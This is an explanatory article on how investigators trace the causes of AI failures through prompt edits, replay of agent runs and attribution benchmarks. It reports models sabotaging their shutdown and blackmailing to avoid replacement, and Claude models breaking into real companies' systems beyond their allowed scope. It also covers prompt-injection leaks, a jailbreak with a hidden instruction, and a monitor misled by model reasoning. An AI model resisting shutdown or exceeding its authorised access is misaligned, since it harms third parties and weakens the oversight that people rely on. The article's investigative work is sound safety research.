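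Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to first name the text that mattered and then make the edit. The edits then more closely matched the passages that human readers had marked as important, but they changed the model's judgement less often. An investigator who chose the more sensible-sounding explanation would therefore have chosen the less accurate one.

The reasoning that many models write before they answer has a similar weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, citing several earlier tests, that such reasoning is typically unfaithful to the model's computation. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting their own behaviour.

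Written reasoning has an advantage over a later explanation because it is part of the text the model continues. It can therefore affect the output, and an investigator can edit it and run the model from that point. If the email assistant wrote that a message had asked for the customer's file, that message is a possible cause of the leak. But the hidden line could have caused the leak even if the reasoning never mentioned it.

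### Taking the clue back to the prompt

Internal evidence can reduce the number of runs an investigator needs. Estimating a leak rate takes many runs, but measuring how active a feature is takes one. If she has found a feature that controls leaking, she can delete passages one by one, measure the feature each time, and then estimate the leak rate only for the few passages whose deletion made it less active.

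It might also help her recognise preemption. If a feature that carries the effect of the role-play was inactive when the chatbot gave out the recipe, the hidden instruction probably produced the recipe before the role-play could. This assumes that no other feature carries the same effect, and the results on circuits give her little reason to be confident of that.

Suppose she finds a feature that responds to the hidden instruction and switches it off, but the recipe still appears. The feature may only detect the instruction, or it may carry the instruction's effect while the role-play and the request are enough to produce the recipe on their own. To find out, she has to delete the role-play and run the prompt with the feature on and off. If the chatbot gives the recipe with the feature on and refuses with it off, the feature carries the instruction's effect, and the recipe in the first test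 came from the role-play and the request.

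## How is a suspected trigger tested by replaying an agent's run?

So far, the email assistant has read one prompt and leaked one file, but a real assistant would probably have taken dozens of steps. It might read the email with the hidden line, add the stranger to the company's address book, save a note to its memory, and answer six other messages before sending the file. Each step adds text to the prompt for the next one, and some steps change things outside the model, such as the address book.

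In a replay, the investigator restores a recorded moment of the run in a sealed copy of the assistant's surroundings, changes something, and lets the assistant continue. This avoids the problems with rerunning only the last step or repeating the whole task live. If the investigator deletes the hidden line from the final prompt and reruns only the last step, the file may well go out again even if the line started everything, because the note and the new contact are still there. If the investigator repeats the whole task live, the inbox has changed since the original run, the assistant may take a different path, and it could send the stranger the file a second time.

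### What someone has to record

Replay is possible only if someone kept the right records. Ezell and colleagues work out which ones an investigator needs to identify system factors, contextual factors and the agent's own errors. They call these errors cognitive and divide them into failures to notice an input, understand it, choose an action or carry it out. (They use the term for patterns in behaviour and don't assume that a model thinks like a person.)

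| Record | Factors it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| System prompt, change logs, logs of the software around the model | System |
| User messages, emails, web pages and other outside text | Contextual |
| Tool versions and errors, and each tool's state before, during and after use | Contextual |
| The model's written reasoning, replies and actions | All three |
| Model version, temperature, random seed, access to the model | All three, mainly by allowing a reconstruction |

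Without these records, even a well-known case stays partly unexplained. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Records also expire, and in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and kept nothing for some customers who had agreements to that effect.

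Ordinary records omit much of what a replay needs. Because OpenClaw doesn't store the prompts its model receives, Gruber and Hilgert looked for ways to rebuild them. The transcript shows what the agent read from and wrote to its memory files, but not what the user changed in a text editor. The list of tools available to the model appears in the runtime logs, which are short-lived. Some model providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning. When the main agent hands a task to a helper, the helper's transcript labels the request as a user message, although no person wrote it.

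*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design for systems whose agents or operators may tamper with the evidence. Separate software that the agents can't influence would record every model call, tool call, message between agents, memory write and delegated task. It would number the entries in each channel so that a missing entry would leave a visible gap. It would also save the seeds, settings, model version and tool responses needed for a replay. HANSARD is not yet a working system, and its designers don't know whether companies could afford to run it.

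### Why the transcript is not enough

People and models both struggle to identify the step that went wrong by reading a transcript, though this would take far fewer resources than replaying the run. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures by teams of agents. Three experts labelled the decisive step in each failure, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. They spent about 84 hours and marked 15 to 30 percent of their answers as uncertain. When models tried to find the same steps, the best method named the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent of the time.

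Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. The models found the right step in 43 to 52 percent of the short runs (9 steps on average) and 25 to 39 percent of the long ones (29 steps on average).

These scores measure agreement with labels that experts chose by studying logs, not by changing a step and running the agents again. Labels can also follow a pattern that has little to do with causes. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined customer-service agents that usually failed by giving up. By convention, the label for such a failure goes on the point where the agent gave up. On three sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step matched the label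 67 to 96 percent of the time without using anything in the logs.

Naagarajan and Streif then used replay to look for a step after which even the correct actions could no longer achieve the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures had one. On failures of this kind, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

Researchers can get reliable labels by planting the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures that researchers made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed. The planted error certainly made the difference in these runs. By contrast, in a collection of 143 natural failures that Naagarajan and Streif cite, 81 percent contained more than one marked error.

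Counting what failed runs have in common can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, asked which channel delivers the attacks that succeed against agents. They sorted 266 test cases from a public collection of attacks by whether the attack was hidden in a response from an online service or in local material, such as files or the agent's memory. Service responses delivered 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, which makes them look like the main danger.

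Service responses delivered the attack in 84.6 percent of the test cases, so their share of the successes mostly reflects what the benchmark's designers chose to include. Attacks succeeded in 58 percent of cases through service responses and 56 percent through local material. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, Pakhomov and Nijkamp got an odds ratio of 1.15, where 1 means no difference, with a 95 percent interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are therefore compatible with either channel being more dangerous.

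They also counted only the runs in which they could find the moment when the agent first read the attack. Local material then had the higher rate, at 66 percent to 58. But they could find that moment in 97 percent of the service runs and only 69 percent of the local ones, so this comparison isn't reliable either. The 69 percent fell below the 70 percent threshold they had set in advance, and they declared the study unable to answer its question.

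### Restore, change one thing, continue

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who says an agent acted because of something in its history should test the claim by replay. For the hidden line, the investigator would proceed as follows:

1. Restore the assistant and its surroundings to the moment just before it read the email.
2. Let it continue many times with nothing changed, as a control.
3. Restore the same moment and replace the hidden line with an ordinary sentence.
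4. Let it continue equally often.
5. Compare how often the file leaks.

If 60 of 100 unedited continuations leak and 10 of 100 edited ones do, the line raises the risk from that moment on by about 50 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

The unedited control is essential because agents often act differently on a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) took runs in which agents had failed at office tasks for a simulated online shop. They restored each run at a random step, made the agent repeat its original action there, and let it continue. The agent then succeeded 28 percent of the time. Without a control, an investigator who changed something irrelevant at that step could have wrongly concluded that the change caused all of those successes.

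Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred reliably. A real incident may recur only rarely, and rare failures take far more runs to study. If the unedited assistant leaks in 2 percent of continuations, the investigator needs about 150 edited continuations without a leak before she can be reasonably confident that the edit lowered the rate at all.

She can also keep the hidden line's wording but change its apparent source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe this kind of edit along with three others: repairing an error in the history, inserting one, and replacing the history with neutral text of the same length. They cite an experiment in which researchers moved a false claim, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or the model's memory. Models then openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. A similar swap could show whether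 the assistant obeyed the hidden line because of its content or because it seemed to come from someone with authority.

### Is the restored run the same run?

All of this assumes that the restored moment matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in a simulated environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed set of instructions, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved 24 states, restored them exactly as saved, and compared what followed with the original run. The outcome differed for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and for 20 of them when tools failed 20 percent of the time.

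The snapshots had left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers. A computer normally takes these numbers in order from a long fixed sequence that the seed determines. The restored runs used the right seed but started again from the beginning of the sequence, while the original run was already partway through it. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position, all 24 matched at both failure rates.

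Only a comparison with the original run, or with one rebuilt by repeating every recorded step, revealed the problem. Comparing the restored copies with one another would have missed it, because all five came from the same snapshot, started from the same wrong state, and agreed every time. Checking the final result would also have missed it, because the fixed instructions retried each failed tool until it worked, so every run ended with the same result.

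An investigator comparing leak rates only needs restored runs that behave like the original on average, but to say what would have happened in the original run with the same random numbers, she needs an exact replay. That may be impossible with a commercial model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a few identical requests with identical seeds to a model hosted by another company, and none of the four answers they could compare matched. When they used a model on a server they controlled, all 34 answers were reproduced.

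Whether a replay counts as "the same" also depends on what one compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They accepted a replay if its printed text, database changes and test results all matched the original. With the recorded settings, 42 replays passed. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the extra failures under the recorded settings involved only the printed expiry times of login tokens. When they ignored printed text, the totals rose to 66 and 70. But an agent reads that text and might respond to it, so an investigator can't always ignore such differences.

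A replay can pass every check and still differ in ways that matter later. One run passed under both methods, although one copy had used a single login token throughout and the other had used 20. Liu and Lu then logged out and tried the first token again. The single-token copy rejected the token because logging out had cancelled it, while the other copy accepted it. This is only one case, but it points to a general difficulty. An edit often makes the agent do something new, and the new action may depend on a part of the environment that nobody compared.

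### Total and direct effects

The moment the investigator restores also determines which effect she measures. Suppose the assistant leaks in 60 percent of continuations when she changes nothing. If she restores the moment before the assistant read the email and removes the hidden line, the rate falls to 10 percent. This 50-percentage-point drop is the line's total effect, which includes the effect of everything the assistant did because of the line.

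Now suppose she restores a later moment, after the assistant has added the stranger to the address book and saved its note. She deletes the line from the history but keeps the address book and the note as they are, and the rate falls only to 40 percent. This drop of 20 points is the line's direct effect, meaning the effect of the line still being in view after the address book and note have been changed. Someone who ran only this second test would badly underestimate the hidden line's effect.

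The second test also leaves a stranger in the assistant's address book with nothing in the history to explain why. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that a repaired history and a damaged environment may be a combination that could never arise. The total effect is usually the relevant one when asking who caused the leak, so the investigator should restore the run to its state before the suspected event.

Effects that pass through the environment can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents tried to fix a series of bugs in the same program. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of the bugs when researchers reset the program to a correct state each time, but only 36.5 percent when each repair started from the code left by the earlier ones.

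### The point of commitment

An investigator who has no suspected trigger yet has to decide which of dozens of steps to test first. To help with this, the tool in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) goes back to each step in turn, has the same model make that decision again from the same prompt, and runs all later steps afresh. If the harm then occurs less often, the outcome still depended on what happened from that step on.

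Shah's example is a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. Suppose that after reading the message, the agent decides to issue the refund 40 percent of the time, and that every later step carries out its decision. (This figure is also invented.) In the recorded run, the agent issued the refund.

| Step decided again | Refund issued | Change from the recorded run |
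|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 40% | −60 points |
| 2. Decide on the refund | 40% | −60 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write a confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order in step 1 did no harm, yet it appears as important as the decision in step 2, because repeating step 1 also means repeating step 2. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. This "point of commitment" is the last step at which deciding again could still have prevented the harm. Here it is step 2, although someone reading the transcript might have blamed step 3, where the money left the account.

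The rule identifies a decision but not the text that led to it, so the investigator still has to edit the prompt at that step. Shah's tool allows this and can also force a different action, replace a tool's result or swap the model.

The rule can also find nothing if the hidden instruction works every time. Having the agent decide again at any step would then change nothing, and every effect would be zero. The method detects decisions that could have gone the other way by chance, so it misses the most reliable triggers. Editing the suspected text would still expose them.

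When a failure requires two separate mistakes, the rule identifies only the later one. Shah's tool can also calculate Shapley values for the steps, and in a test with two equally necessary mistakes, it assigned them values of 0.44 and 0.45. However, Shah validated both methods only on small artificial models with a known answer, and neither method covers tools with real side effects.

### When several steps pass the test

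Replay can confirm more than one answer about what caused a failure. In ReplayRCA, 13 recent models each read the same 62 failed runs and chose one step and one replacement action for each run. The original agent then continued the run from that point five times. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the control, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model, possibly because they contained several independent mistakes.

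In one run, an agent handled a customer's claim for late deliveries but didn't send the email that the task required. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five in the control. Two other models made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three out of five, compared with none in the control. Five continuations are too few to be sure that the second repair worked, but if both repairs worked, steps 34 and 43 were both causes of the failure.

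In a clearer hypothetical case from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount would prevent the failure. Canale and Soulis count both as right answers, because an operator wants a correction that works. An investigator who wants to know where the trouble began needs a reason beyond the replay results to prefer step 5.

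Agreement among readers doesn't establish which step was the trigger either. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87 percent of the runs, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

### When no single agent makes a difference

With several agents, every suspect can instead fail the test. Suppose a company runs three assistants, and if one doesn't send a requested file, another will. The investigator removes each in turn, and the file leaks every time. The leak is overdetermined, as in the poison prompt, but by agents rather than passages. Sardianos and colleagues worry that someone could arrange this on purpose, spreading a harmful act over interchangeable agents so that none appears responsible. They call this "attribution laundering".

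HANSARD includes a number meant to expose it. Let $D$ be the drop in the probability of harm when the investigator removes all $n$ agents at once, and let $d_i$ be the drop when she removes only agent $i$. The measure is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}{D}$$

For the three interchangeable assistants, the individual effects are all 0 and the joint effect is 1, so $\rho = 1$. If one assistant alone caused the leak, $\rho = 0$. If the leak required all three, each individual effect would be 1, and $\rho = 1 - 3/1 = -2$.

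An investigator can therefore conclude from a value near 1 that the harm came from the group, even though no single member was necessary. The investigator can't infer motive from it, because companies often run spare agents for reliability, which produces the same value.

A low value can also hide redundancy. Suppose one assistant has to find the file, and either of the other two can then send it. Removing the first assistant stops the leak, but removing only one of the others doesn't, so the individual effects are 1, 0 and 0, and $\rho = 0$. A single culprit would give the same value, even though this case also involves two interchangeable senders. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't studied such mixed cases or calibrated the measure.

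To find out what each agent contributed, an investigator can use Halpern's definition of a cause, which lets her hold some facts as they actually were. If the first of the three interchangeable assistants sent the file while the others stood by, she can remove the first and keep the other two from stepping in. The leak stops, so the first assistant is a cause, and she reports that she had to keep two others inactive to show it. If all three sent the file, removing one while the others act as they did doesn't stop the leak, so she has to remove all three together.

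## What have published investigations of model misbehaviour established?

When a model misbehaves in public, its developer often announces a cause and sometimes describes the tests behind it. xAI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts is a few paragraphs long. The argument over models that sabotage their own shutdown depends on a rewritten instruction. Anthropic has published dozens of experiments on Claude models that broke into real companies' systems, and it changed its explanation during that work.

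### Grok's three lines

Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated some of Grok's code. By the next morning it had noticed Grok's antisemitic posts, and after 16 hours it took the chatbot offline. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had accidentally brought back an old set of instructions. The company then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" and picked out three "operative lines". These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people; to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering; and to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

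xAI therefore gave causes at two levels, and they don't compete. The code change put the lines in the prompt, and the lines changed the replies. If xAI is right about both, undoing the update or deleting the lines would have prevented the posts. The code change matters more to someone who wants to stop old instructions from slipping back in, and the lines matter more to someone who writes instructions for chatbots.

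xAI said that the line about tone made Grok go along with other people's earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones. If so, the line and the hateful posts worked together to produce the output, as the role-play and the request did in the poison prompt.

The public evidence that the code change of 7 July caused the posts is mostly timing, since they came soon after it. But only a few days earlier, Elon Musk had promoted another update that was supposed to improve Grok's answers "significantly", so the timing doesn't single out the code change. xAI could have tested whether the code change was responsible by reversing only that change. Instead, it announced that it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system.

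The public evidence that the three lines caused the posts is weaker. xAI's explanation, as Engadget and Willison reproduce it, contains no rates, no results for combinations of lines and no controls. Three lines make only eight combinations, and the rate of hateful replies for each would have shown in what sense the lines were "operative". If any one line was enough to produce the posts, the rate would have fallen only when all three were removed, whereas if all three were needed, removing any one would have lowered it. xAI's wording is consistent with both possibilities, and also with the line about tone accounting for the whole effect.

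xAI also blamed the instructions rather than the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Ablations can't support that contrast, because they keep the model the same.

The Decoder also reports that the new instructions still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as it could substantiate them. If the old line about political correctness was a main cause, then either the requirement to substantiate claims made a big difference or the old line was harmful only in combination with the others. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because xAI changed too much at once.

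### Shutdown resistance and the missing instruction

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some of them sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this frequently, sometimes even after being warned that a shutdown might come and told to comply. Palisade's experiments eventually covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, so the behaviour was not a fluke. Whether it came from something like a drive for self-preservation remained in dispute.

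Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a simpler explanation in the same environment. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that it often interpreted the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle and considered whether the real test was to get round it. When the team rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the maths, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped sabotaging the shutdown. In another version, the team asked the models to shut down only after finishing the problems, and they complied every time. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the behaviour in this environment, though they did not rule out self-preservation.

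If a clear instruction stops the sabotage, then the lack of that instruction caused it in the but-for sense, because the sabotage would not have happened if the instruction had been there. But the same is true of every other sentence that would have stopped it, and the original prompt lacked all of them. Aspirin may cure Ann's headache, but she didn't get the headache from a lack of aspirin. To single out one missing sentence as the cause, an investigator has to argue that the prompt should have contained it. That is easy to argue for a clear order of priorities, but the argument has to come from outside the experiment.

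The edit also can't reveal what the instruction overcame. Suppose a model sabotages the shutdown whenever its reasons for staying on outweigh the instruction to allow it. One model gives a weight of 4 to finishing the maths and none to staying on for its own sake. Another gives 2.5 to the maths and 1.5 to staying on. For both, the unclear instruction weighs 3 and the clear one weighs 6. (The numbers are invented.)

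| Version of the test | Task only | Task and self-preservation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 4 against 3 | 4 against 3 | Both sabotage |
| Clear priority for shutdown | 4 against 6 | 4 against 6 | Both comply |
| Shutdown after the task | 0 against 3 | 1.5 against 3 | Both comply |

The two models behave identically in all three versions, although only one has any preference for staying on. The experiments do rule out a preference strong enough to outweigh the instruction by itself. A weaker one could be tested for by letting the model finish the maths and then asking it much less firmly to shut down. If that request weighed only 1, only the model with a preference for staying on would refuse.

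Critics of the Google DeepMind study accepted its data but not its explanation. One argued that the models had worked out that staying on helps to finish the task, and had simply given more weight to an explicit order. On this view the sabotage is still worrying, because a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, and nobody can list every unwanted shortcut in a prompt. The critic also predicted that a general instruction, such as to obey the user's intent, would not have stopped the sabotage. A member of the team agreed, but argued that this was because a model that takes the shutdown notice for a test has misjudged what the user intends.

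The team mainly answered that a goal is much less dangerous when it comes from the prompt and a sentence there can override it than when a model carries it from task to task. The dispute is therefore mostly about which kind of goal is more worrying. Another reply cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement even though nobody had given them an explicit goal. Resistance may therefore require a conflict with an assigned task in Palisade's environment but not in others.

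### Anthropic's first explanation

AI companies often measure a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a made-up company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model gained access to real organisations' systems instead. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

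Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the intrusions mainly to this error. The models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations, and the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also found some cause for optimism, because the newest of the three models stopped when it realised its target was real.

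A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two causes within the models. The models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and they were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Anthropic still thought that the test set-up had contributed.

The full assessment followed in September. In it, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on the models' statements about them. It also found that one of its automated monitors could make the same mistake. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions in the worst incident when the record included the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. The company also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

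The first explanation is causal and can be tested by replay. If a belief in the simulation led to the intrusions, weakening that belief should make the models less likely to go ahead. Anthropic tried various edits at chosen moments, usually with another model standing in for the tools. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Edit | What Anthropic measured | Without the edit | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
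| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the system is real | Says the system may be real | 11% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 | The same signs | Acts outside the test environment | About 45% | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted scope, last in the prompt | Stops | 0% | 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stops | 0% | 40% |
| Research model | An invented company in place of the real one | Stops within ten turns | 5.5% | 0% |
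| Research model | Reasoning that starts by asserting the target is real | Stops within ten turns | 5.5% | 100% |
| Research model | Reasoning that starts with a neutral sentence | Stops within ten turns | 5.5% | 14% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing the target is an established business | Acts on the real system | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target that forbids access | Acts on the real system | 69% | 23% |
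| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator that forbids access | Acts on the real system | 69% | 0% |

### What Mythos 5 believed

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published harmful software in a public repository, 15 outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model described its environment as a simulation for most of the run.

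The signs that the system was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. Anthropic takes this as evidence that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. That reading is fair, but it depends on how far the edit weakened the model's belief that it was in a simulation. The 88 percent includes hedged remarks, such as one that the system looked real or was a very complete simulation. After similar edits, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The share of answers acknowledging that they might rose only from 10 to 17 percent, with overlapping margins of error. The model could therefore still have believed fairly firmly that it was in a simulation.

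A more direct edit had a much larger effect. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the rate of the original action fell to zero, although in 22 percent of these runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This suggests that some belief about the simulation did affect the model's behaviour. The experiments cast more doubt on the claim that the belief was reasonable. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so at only 1 percent of its steps.

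The decision to continue may have partly caused the belief. Anthropic interrupted the recorded run at many points to ask about real-world effects. Soon after the model committed to its plan, it acknowledged possible effects in nearly 90 percent of its answers. By step 250 this had fallen to about 15 percent, although evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating. When the model conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the concession 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled down its plans 7 percent of the time. If the plan helped produce the belief, the prompt's false statement about internet access can't fully explain that belief.

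Anthropic also looked for a mismatch between the model's words and its internal states, using a tool that translates those states into sentences. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model mentioned a simulation, the translation suggested that the surroundings were real. Anthropic calls this weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

### Reminders and prohibitions

The reminder was an instruction to Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task. Its effect fell from 90 percent when it was the last thing in the prompt to 55, 45 and 40 percent after one, two and three further turns. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent actions make it more likely to continue. But the reminder might also have become less effective because it was no longer the most recent text. Replacing the model's actions after the reminder with neutral text of the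 same length would help distinguish between the two explanations.

In July, Anthropic thought the models would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. As in the shutdown debate, this treats the absence of a sentence that might have prevented the harm as the cause of the harm. The company's later simulations make the prediction doubtful. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of 150 runs, on tasks that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Anthropic warns that the rate is probably inflated, because another model was trying to provoke misbehaviour. Even so, stating the scope was clearly not enough to keep Mythos 5 within it.

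A separate incident also makes the configuration error look less central. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately allowed internet access in one of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious, it tried to get harmful code into a software project run by someone unconnected with the test.

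The institute's researchers examined that run in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In long runs, a summary replaces the model's earlier history. The researchers edited this summary to suggest or state that the project's maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it directly about its target.

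After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of scope, but even after 16 it still attacked in every sample. Adding a section that explicitly said not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples.

This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's that a model's actions can be inconsistent with its stated beliefs, because here the direct answers changed a great deal but the behaviour did not. The inconsistency also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of being in a simulation.

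A model's answer to a question may still be a poor measure of what guides it during a task. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. A model that never mentions harm while working can still answer correctly when asked about it, but it may have formed that judgement only because of the question.

The two investigations also differ on what stops Mythos 5. One flat statement about the target stopped the model in Anthropic's runs, while 16 edits conveying the same thing had no effect in the institute's. The edits differed in wording and position, and the runs were at different stages of different plans. Neither result supports a general rule about how much evidence the model needs.

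### The stop that rarely recurred

An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, was working on its assigned target machine when the test environment automatically shut that machine down. The model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a sealed copy, and broke into a third party's system. Later it came across the name of a real company, declared the target out of bounds, and stopped.

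This behaviour had made Anthropic optimistic in July. But when the company restarted the run from the moment of recognition and let the model continue for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of the reruns, so the original stop was probably luck.

The low rate doesn't mean that the company's name was irrelevant. With an invented name or other obviously fake details, the model never stopped. If the true rate without the real name is zero, Tian and Pearl's lower limit for the probability of necessity is

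$$\frac{0.055 - 0}{0.055} = 1$$

so the stop that did happen would not have happened without it. A finite number of reruns can't establish a rate of exactly zero, and if it were really 1 percent, the limit would fall to 0.82. Either way, the name was probably necessary for the stop and very far from sufficient.

The model might have stopped eventually. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions and about a 90 percent chance within 400. But a model that has once reasoned its way to continuing may well do so again. Anthropic raises both possibilities and doesn't know which is more likely.

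Anthropic made the model's reasoning begin with a given sentence. The neutral sentence in the table, which took no position on whether the target was real, still raised the rate from 5.5 to 14 percent. It is therefore a useful control, because comparing the other openings with the unedited run would mix the effect of their content with the effect of interrupting the model. Compared with the neutral opening, asserting that the target was real raised the rate by 86 percentage points. This shows only what the model does once it has that conclusion, and in most reruns it didn't act on that conclusion by itself.

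Another edit, which let the model end an impossible task without penalty, worked at an earlier stage. With it, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its original target. It seems that the intrusion would not have happened if the model had been allowed to stop, if its target had stayed online, or if someone had closed the internet connection. Unlike the poison prompt, which had no but-for cause, this incident had several, and different people could have changed each of them.

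### Different beliefs behind similar intrusions

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to its fictional target's. Unlike Mythos 5, it recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

The edits show that Opus 4.7's actions depended on whether it had permission. Adding a record that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, while adding a notice forbidding access cut the rate of action by two thirds, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. Both edits insert new text into the run, so the presence of an insertion alone can't explain the difference between them.

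However, the model's assumption that it had permission was shallow. It said yes 75 percent of the time when asked whether it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that it had no such permission. In reruns, the model raised the question of ownership or authorisation in its reasoning only 1.5 percent of the time.

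In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error, as did seven further attempts. It then broke into a third party's machine. In its reasoning, it treated such machines as part of the exercise 87 percent of the time and never called them simulated. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others.

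The July explanation, that the models reasonably believed they were in a simulation, fits none of the four well. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real, and the early Opus 4.6 did not mention a simulation. Mythos 5 and the research model did call their surroundings simulated, but both had read the evidence selectively. When Anthropic replayed the research model's long deliberation, the model wrongly concluded in 75 percent of the replays that the internet was simulated, so its original conclusion was not a rare result.

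Anthropic acknowledges that all these reruns continue from a history that already contains many of the model's own actions, so they don't show what effect the same text would have had from the start. Anthropic also used other models to classify most of the results, and it trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute rates.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic next investigated why its models so readily explained evidence away. It tested models on 12 simulated scenarios and had another model score their reasoning from 1 (unbiased) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Several older models did worse, and the newest, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, averaged below 2.

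The company then searched the records of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Milder forms of biased reasoning, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically allowed, fell from 3.4 percent of Mythos 5's attempts early in this training to 2 percent near the end. If training had consistently rewarded such reasoning, the rate should have risen.

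One pattern resembled the incident more closely. In about 0.025 percent of training attempts, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these cases came from computer tasks in which a fault made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic suspects that training on so many simulations may bias models towards assuming they are in one. But this behaviour also became rarer as training went on.

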